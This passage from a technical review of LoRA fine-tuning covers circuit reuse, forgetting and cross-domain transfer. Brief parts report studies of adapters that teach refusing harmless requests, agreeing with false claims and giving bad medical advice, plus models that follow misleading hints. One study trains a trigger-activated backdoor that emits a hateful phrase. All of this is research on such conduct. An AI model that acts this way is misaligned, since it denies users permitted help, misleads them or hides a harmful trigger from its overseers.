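Pandere and colleagues call the outcome "gating", meaning that tuning reweights an existing circuit. However, they decided in advance to classify models by the overlap of heads and to use edges only to refine the classification. Under that rule, a model with the same heads and entirely different edges would still count as gated. Someone who gave priority to edges would describe two of the three models as partly rewired.

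Both overlaps are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two circuits from the same model would be. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides this comparison for anchoring, the tendency of a low or high number in the prompt to influence an answer. The base and instruction-tuned circuits shared about two thirds of their edges at the 5% cut-off. But the circuits for low and high anchors within a single model also shared only about two thirds, so changing the prompt altered the circuit about as much as tuning the model did.

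The choice of method matters even more. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two gradient-based methods with ACDC, an older method that tests edges one at a time. The edges ACDC found overlapped with those of either gradient method about a tenth as much as the two gradient methods' edges overlapped with each other. ACDC's overlap was still 7 to 25 times what chance would produce, though the comparison used only ten pairs of prompts. Applying different methods to the same model could therefore suggest more "rewiring" than using either method to compare the model with its tuned version.

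### Old parts with new connections

Better measurements would not settle whether old nodes with new edges make a new mechanism. Elhage and colleagues describe a pair of attention heads that shows why they might. One head marks each word with the word that came before it. The other attends to an earlier position whose mark matches the current word and copies the word at that position. Together, they can continue a phrase that has already occurred, which neither can do alone. If fine-tuning connected two such heads for the first time, the model would gain a new algorithm built from existing components.

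However, a transformer's components are already connected before fine-tuning, because they all share the residual stream. The strength of an edge depends on how well the directions that the later component reads match those that the earlier one writes. A "new" edge is therefore often a weak edge that has become strong enough to pass the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit. Whether to call it new is a question of degree, as it is for a direction that the base matrix barely used.

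Reconnecting existing components counts as reuse in this report, but that label can mislead about the circuit as a whole. Wang and colleagues also trained Pythia on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. The base model solved 0.9% of them, and after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning it solved about 60% to 65%. Even if every component in the tuned circuit already existed in the base model, it would be odd to say that training merely enhanced an existing mechanism for two-step arithmetic.

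They also merged the circuits for the two single steps and compared the result with the circuit for the combined problem. The two shared 470 of their 1,000 highest-scoring edges, compared with 357 for two different single-step tasks. This suggests that the model built part of the new ability from the same connections as the simpler ones, but more than half of the top edges remain unexplained.

A causal test would be more informative than counting edges. A researcher could run the tuned model while restoring the base model's values along only the edges that changed. If this removed the gain from tuning, and restoring an equal number of unchanged edges had little effect, the changed edges would be responsible for the gain.

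Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran a related test in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They compared versions of a model from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made it more likely to follow misleading hints. In six middle layers, they swapped the two versions' attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and left all the weights unchanged. In both models they tested, the swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. Most of the change therefore depended on how existing heads distributed their attention, which is a form of reconnecting.

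### Circuit studies of LoRA from 2026

Gupta and colleagues also used LoRA and found a clear case of reuse. They studied multiple-choice questions with an incorrect hint, such as "I think the answer is B", which often leads models to abandon a correct answer. In three of the five models they examined, restoring the outputs of eight heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches.

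They then tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations without hints. In chat format, the tuned model followed hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. They had already identified eight heads in a different tuned version of the same base model. Restoring those heads reversed 54% to 73% of the switches, while restoring random heads reversed at most 3%. The model could hardly have learned a new circuit for following hints from so few examples, none of which contained hints.

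The base model could also follow hints without fine-tuning. When Gupta and colleagues placed eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, it chose the suggested answer on 69% of hinted questions, up from 22%. In its plain chat format, it rarely answered correctly, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change. The adapter may mostly have taught it to answer questions in that format, which exposed a weakness it already had.

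In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices of a small Qwen model and measured how much the prediction changed when they disabled each attention or MLP block. The MLPs accounted for 58% of the total effect, although the adapters had not modified them. This fits the earlier point that frozen layers can turn a change in their input into a larger change in behaviour.

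A layer's importance in the base model also predicted its importance after tuning, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.89 across five sets of adapters. This is consistent with reuse but only weak evidence for it, because a layer that every prediction depends on would score highly in both models. The first three layers were important for all four datasets, even though Wang and colleagues found little change in the early layers. Every prediction may depend on these layers whether or not tuning changes them. The other important layers varied considerably between datasets.

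The best recent evidence on whether the type of task matters comes from *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026). Loos and Eberle trained rank-32 adapters for 12 tasks on each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores a key and a value for each token in every attention layer, which it uses to retrieve information when processing later tokens. Loos and Eberle let the tuned model read the prompt, then gave its stored keys and values to the base model, which wrote the answer. In some runs, they also supplied the tuned model's keys and values for the answer as the base model wrote it.

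The results depended on what the adapter had learned:

| What the adapter taught | Examples | Did the base model show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests | Mostly yes |
| Dispositions | Giving bad medical advice, agreeing with false claims | Largely yes |
| Capabilities | Extracting structured records, converting Georgian spelling to sounds | Mostly no |

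For example, the Qwen2.5 model tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model never did, but its rate rose to 4.8% when it used the tuned model's keys and values. Giving tuned models the base model's keys and values mostly removed their learned conventions and dispositions, and usually had much less effect on capabilities.

Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were identical in every training example, such as those that mark the end of the user's message. Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA writes something like a steering vector into these positions, and that this activates behaviour the base model can already produce. For conventions and dispositions, this is strong evidence that LoRA reuses existing mechanisms, because the base model's weights generate the answer.

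The result for capabilities supports Wang and colleagues' objection to studies of easy tasks. When fine-tuning teaches a model to do something it did badly, the base model usually can't do it using only the keys and values that the tuned model stored for the prompt. This doesn't prove that the adapter built new components. The adapter also changes the queries and other computations while the model generates its answer, and it could do so by amplifying or reconnecting existing components. The difference between capabilities and conventions also depends on how the model is trained. In Loos and Eberle's experiments, conventions relied less on the stored keys and values with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

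Another approach is to look for the circuit inside the adapter. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to a trigger with a hateful phrase. Their version of LoRA uses only the adapter's few most active directions at each token. Removing a small set of these directions eliminated the response on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the trigger. In ordinary LoRA, the corresponding circuit covered half or more of the adapter. The behaviour was new, but the base models could presumably already write the phrase, so the adapter may only have had to connect the phrase to the trigger.

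## Evidence from performance in other domains

Wang, He and Ling claim that the directions an adapter learns make the tuned model transfer poorly to the same task in a new domain. Surprisingly few studies of LoRA have measured this kind of transfer.

### Three kinds of loss

Suppose an engineer trains an adapter to choose word senses in newspaper articles. The tuned model could then disappoint her in three ways.

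- *Forgetting:* it answers school science questions less well than the base model did.
- *Poor cross-domain transfer:* it chooses the right senses in newspapers but often the wrong ones in medical notes.
- *Interference between tasks:* after she trains it on a second task, it gets worse at word senses in newspapers.

Most of the evidence concerns forgetting. In their single-task experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues measured loss on text like the pretraining data and scores on unrelated tasks, although they write about "out-of-distribution generalization". Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Shuttleworth and colleagues also tested interference by training on six tasks in sequence, and Yao and colleagues tested it by training on eight domains in turn. The word-sense experiment tested the same task in a new domain.

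An adapter can transfer poorly because little of what it learned carries over to the new domain, or because it damaged an ability the base model had. Suppose the base model chooses the right sense of a word 60% of the time in both newspapers and medical notes, and the tuned model scores 85% in newspapers. If the tuned model scores 65% in the notes, the adapter still helps slightly there. If it scores 50%, the adapter has done damage. The gap between the tuned model's two scores isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a researcher also needs the base model's score in the new domain.

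### Does LoRA forget less?

The usual view that LoRA protects a model's old abilities comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They tuned Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using either instructions with answers or up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

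| Training | New skill, LoRA | New skill, full fine-tuning | Old abilities, LoRA | Old abilities, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Code, instructions | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

(LoRA has rank 256 here, except for the 50.9%, which is from rank 64. The scores for new and old abilities don't always come from the same checkpoint.)

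For code, LoRA preserved 7 to 10 points more of the old abilities than full fine-tuning did. For mathematics, the difference was under one point, and Biderman and colleagues concluded that full fine-tuning could offer the better trade-off there. The mathematical web pages caused the least forgetting of the four datasets, perhaps because they consist largely of ordinary English sentences.

Higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more. Full fine-tuning forgot the most, although it produces almost no strong intruder dimensions. The pattern across ranks therefore does not clearly support the extension account, even though a higher rank leaves room for more new directions.

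Later work has made the comparison less favourable to LoRA. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared RoBERTa models that were equally accurate on the tuned task. LoRA still usually forgot less, so its advantage doesn't come only from learning less. At high learning rates, however, it forgot more than full fine-tuning. *Least but not Last* (2026) reports forgetting scores of 6.6 for LoRA and 5.3 for full fine-tuning in one set of tests, and 0.4 for LoRA and 2.7 for full fine-tuning in another.

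The same paper tested adapters that start from the base matrix's own singular vectors. In the first set of tests, starting from intermediate vectors cut the forgetting score to between 2 and 3, while starting from the strongest gave a higher score, so the choice of starting vectors affects forgetting. Adapters can also move away from the directions they start from. Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions even in adapters that started from the strongest singular vectors.

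A penalty during training can also reduce forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) estimates which weight changes would most harm performance on the original domain and penalises those changes most. A simple version of this penalty preserved about 4 percentage points more of the original performance than ordinary LoRA. Stronger penalties preserved more but slowed or reduced learning.

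The most encouraging recent result comes from Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*. They trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 kinds of event. A larger model supplied 200,000 labels and the reasoning for each. The table compares training on labels alone with training on both labels and reasoning, using the same setting.

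| Test | Base model | Labels only | Labels and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines: written answer correct | 77.3% | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| Headlines: most probable label correct | 52.6% | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 62.2% | 62.5% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.7% | 53.9% | 52.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 84.3% | 84.5% | 85.0% |

Training on labels alone worked better for the headlines than training on both reasoning and labels, and neither version lost general ability. The version with reasoning still did worse after the reasoning was shortened to about a quarter of its length, and also when the reasoning and the labels were given separate adapters.

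However, Ashkboos and colleagues selected these five settings from a grid of 432 training runs with labels alone, keeping only those that beat the base model on every test. If tuning left the three general abilities unchanged, noise alone should put about one setting in eight above the base model on all three, or at least 18 settings even if the 432 runs include three random seeds for each. So many of the rejected settings probably lost some general ability, though some may have failed on the headlines instead. The result shows that LoRA can preserve general abilities, but not that it usually does. Four of the five settings used a learning rate of 0.00005, and four set α to a quarter of the rank, so gentle updates seem to help.

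Their headline test used the same kind of data as the training, so the study doesn't measure cross-domain transfer.

### One adapter design, two training objectives

Detecting fake speech is a good test of transfer because the task stays the same while the fakes change. Each speech generator leaves its own traces in the sound, and a detector trained on today's generators will encounter speech from new ones. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it rejects real speech. It is often below 1% when the training and test recordings come from the same collection, but much higher on other collections.

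In *Generalizable speech deepfake detection via meta-learned LoRA*, Laakkonen, Kukanov and Hautamäki (2025) looked for a training objective that would transfer better. They added LoRA to the attention matrices of Wav2Vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model, and trained the adapters together with a classifier that labels each recording as real or fake. The training recordings came from one collection with six kinds of fake, and the test recordings included other kinds of fake and recordings from other collections.

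Ordinary training pools the six kinds. The alternative, meta-learning for domain generalization, rehearses a change of domain at every step:

1. Split the kinds of fake at random into two groups.
2. Use the first group's loss F to take a trial step from the current weights θ to θ′ = θ − a∇F(θ), where a is the size of the step.
3. Measure the loss G on the second group at θ′.
4. Discard the trial step and update θ in the direction −(∇F(θ) + b∇G(θ′)), where b sets the weight of the second group.

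The second gradient does not reinforce a change that helps only with the fakes in the first group. With the same adapter size and data, training with this objective gave substantially better detection in new domains. Adding low-rank updates to frozen weights therefore does not by itself explain poor transfer.

Kukanov, Laakkonen and Hautamäki (2026), in *How Meta-Learning Shapes LoRA Adapter Geometry in Speech Deepfake Detection*, then compared the rank-16 adapters that the two objectives had produced, with five random seeds for each. For every trained number in an adapter, they multiplied the square of its total change by the average squared gradient of the loss. The product is large only where the adapter changed *and* the loss is sensitive to the change. They converted the products for each matrix into shares pᵢ that add up to 1 and calculated

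effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equal shares give an effective number of 4. If one share is 97% and the other three are 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2.

They also measured the stable rank of each update, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Stable rank measures how evenly the update's strength is spread across its directions. The table shows how the domain-generalising adapters differed from the ordinary ones.

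| Attention matrix | Effective number | Stable rank of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Query | −19.4% | −10.8% |
| Key | −19.3% | −10.9% |
| Value | +6.6% | +10.7% |
| Output | +29.4% | +14.6% |

The change in effective number had the same sign in all five seeds, except for the value matrices. Kukanov and colleagues suggest, based on the query and key results, that the new objective produces a compact attention pattern that works for many kinds of fake. They also suggest that it spreads the output over more directions, instead of relying on the few that encode quirks of one collection, such as silences or audio compression. They call the link between this geometry and better transfer a hypothesis.

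Laakkonen and colleagues trained the classifier along with the adapters, so part of the better transfer may come from the classifier. Swapping the classifiers between the two kinds of model would test this.

Kukanov and colleagues also added random noise to the adapters and found that the ordinary detector's scores varied more than the other detector's. With noise 1% as large as the adapter, the variances were 0.56 and 0.11, respectively. But variance depends on the scale of the scores. If the ordinary detector's scores were 2.3 times as large overall, that alone would produce the difference.

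In the study, the adapters that transferred better spread their writing to the residual stream over more directions. This is evidence against a simple version of the extension account, in which writing along more directions makes transfer worse. But the study compares two adapters with each other and not with the base model, so it can't show whether either one added new directions.

### Borrowing adapters for unfamiliar tasks

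Another way to handle an unfamiliar task is to combine adapters trained for other tasks. *HiLoRA* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this without further training. It represents each adapter by 20 examples from its training data and selects the adapters whose examples most resemble the new input. For each token, it then activates only the pairs of input and output directions whose input directions respond most strongly. A familiar task typically activates one or two adapters, and an unfamiliar one up to 11.

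One experiment tested LLaMA2-7B on a group of tasks after leaving out all the adapters for that group. Each score below is an average of several measures, such as accuracy and overlap with a reference text.

| Group left out | All other adapters merged | Average of their outputs | HiLoRA | The tasks' own adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 11.7 | 43.6 | 46.5 | 63.1 |
| Question answering | 10.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 59.7 |
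| Structured data to text | 24.9 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Resolving pronouns | 7.0 | 60.7 | 61.6 | 48.0 |

The abstract reports gains of "up to 55%" over earlier methods, which matches HiLoRA's 54.6-point lead over the merged adapters on pronouns. But averaging the outputs scores within a point of HiLoRA on that group.

Han and colleagues attribute the collapse of the merged adapters to interference. But averaging (second column) also keeps every adapter active, and it works far better. The collapse may therefore depend on how the merging combined the matrices rather than on the mere presence of unrelated directions.

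Missing coverage seems to be the larger problem in the first three groups, where HiLoRA falls 13 to 17 points short of the tasks' own adapters. Selecting adapters carefully can't supply skills that none of them learned. The table has no score for the base model, so it doesn't show how much the borrowed adapters help. Averaging dozens of adapters may weaken each one so much that the result is close to the base model.

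*Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) reports a similar drop. With 48 curated adapters, its method scored 101.2 on a normalised scale when the pool included adapters for the test tasks and 88.4 when it did not. Adding adapters from public repositories raised the score without matching adapters to 89.6 but lowered the score with them to 100.2.

Transfer between closely related tasks can be much better. In *Insights from Transfer Learning Experiments with Word-in-Context and Word Sense Disambiguation Models*, Mujko and Schlechtweg (2026) trained an encoder on either word sense disambiguation or word-in-context, the task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Models trained on disambiguation did well on word-in-context, and those trained on word-in-context beat the baselines on disambiguation. Mujko and Schlechtweg infer that both tasks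 rely on shared representations of a word's meaning in context.

Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model something about word senses that is useful beyond the task it was trained on. However, the result doesn't specifically concern LoRA. It also involves a change of task rather than domain, so it leaves open whether a model tuned on newspapers would do well on medical notes.

### Four explanations of poor transfer

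A tuned model could do badly in a new domain for at least four reasons, and several may apply to the same adapter. Each suggests a different intervention.

| Possible cause | What the researcher changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| New directions tied to the training domain | Weakens only those directions | Accuracy in the new domain recovers more than after an equal cut to other parts of the update |
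| An update too strong for the base weights | Weakens the whole update | Accuracy recovers, and by a similar amount whichever directions she cuts |
| Shortcuts in the training data | Retrains on data without the shortcut | Accuracy recovers at the same rank and update strength |
| Shifted answer format or calibration | Corrects the scores or restricts the answers | Accuracy recovers with the weights unchanged |

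Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced forgetting by weakening intruder dimensions, the new directions that low-rank adaptation adds to the weights, but they did not test the tuned task in another domain. If weakening these directions restored accuracy there, they must have been interfering with something the base model could do. If accuracy fell, they were helping. If nothing changed, the adapter may lack coverage, so that text from the new domain doesn't activate them properly.

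The researcher can test for missing coverage by setting the activation along the direction to its usual value for the correct sense in the training domain. If the model then answers correctly, the later layers still work as trained, and the adapter is only failing to recognise the sense in unfamiliar text.

**Update strength.** The theory in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, by Koubbi and colleagues, and the finance study, where gentle settings passed every test, both suggest that the size of the update matters. But this evidence also concerns forgetting, and an update can preserve general knowledge while learning the task too narrowly. The two problems should be distinguishable in practice, because an update that is too strong should also damage unrelated abilities, while a shortcut could hurt transfer without affecting those abilities.

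Newspaper sentences about financial banks often contain numbers, while those about river banks seldom do. An adapter could therefore learn the shortcut of choosing the financial sense of "bank" whenever a number appears nearby. To check, a researcher could add a number to a sentence about a river bank and see whether the answer changes. She could then retrain the adapter on data in which numbers are equally common with both senses.

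The fake-speech experiment comes close to this kind of intervention. It kept the same data but used an objective that discourages reliance on cues specific to a few kinds of fake, and transfer improved. Shortcuts are therefore a likely cause of the ordinary adapters' failures, though the objective may also have helped in other ways.

In the finance study by Ashkboos and colleagues, the measured gain from fine-tuning on labels depended heavily on the scoring method. Accuracy rose by 3 points when they scored the answers the model wrote, but by 31 points when they scored the label to which the model gave the highest probability. The base model could evidently name the right event far more often than its label probabilities suggested. In a new domain, a tuned model might have the opposite problem, ranking the labels well but writing its answers in a form the test doesn't accept.

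A constant shift in scores can't explain every case of poor transfer. Fake-speech detectors do much worse on new collections even when measured by equal error rate, which removes any such shift by choosing a threshold on each test set. In *OYXOY* (2023), calibration carried over to a new task. On the word-in-context task, a model trained to select word senses in Modern Greek beat a model trained specifically for it, even without a new decision threshold.

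### Is extension necessary or sufficient for poor transfer?

An adapter can tune old directions too narrowly, so extension isn't necessary. Suppose the base model has two cues for "bank", one from the topic of the sentence and one from nearby figures, and assigns the river sense if their sum is positive. For "The ferry left the north bank at 9.30 with 40 passengers", the topic contributes 1 and the figures contribute −0.5. The sum is 0.5, so the base model correctly assigns the river sense.

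Suppose an adapter trained on newspapers amplifies the figures cue fivefold, because that cue is very reliable in newspapers. The total becomes 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the tuned model predicts the money sense. It now fails on a sentence that the base model got right, even though it has gained no new direction.

Experiments show that this kind of harm can happen, but they have not yet shown it in cross-domain transfer. At a high learning rate, Yao and colleagues' scaling method worsened predictions in earlier domains, even though it could only rescale inputs that the matrices already used. A researcher could test transfer by training such scaling factors on one domain and evaluating the same task in another.

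Extension probably does not guarantee poor transfer either, since a new direction may capture a distinction that holds in every domain. Wang, He and Ling's redesigned adapter transferred better after they concentrated capacity in the layers where the new directions had appeared. The domain-generalising speech adapters also transferred better while writing more broadly. These results do not settle the matter, because neither experiment showed that the directions responsible for the better transfer were new.

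Extension could still make poor transfer more likely, because a new direction is learned only from the adapter's training data. Wang, Gu and Huang removed the part of each update that lay outside the base matrix's strong directions, and performance on other tasks partly recovered. This gives the idea some support, but removing part of an update also weakens it, which may itself explain the recovery. They also tested other tasks, not the same task in a new domain.

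A fairer comparison would use two adapters with the same training data, training-domain accuracy and update strength. One would stay within the base matrix's strong output directions throughout training, while the other would be free to leave them. If the free adapter did worse in new domains across several tasks and random seeds, the difference would measure how much the freedom to add new directions harms transfer.
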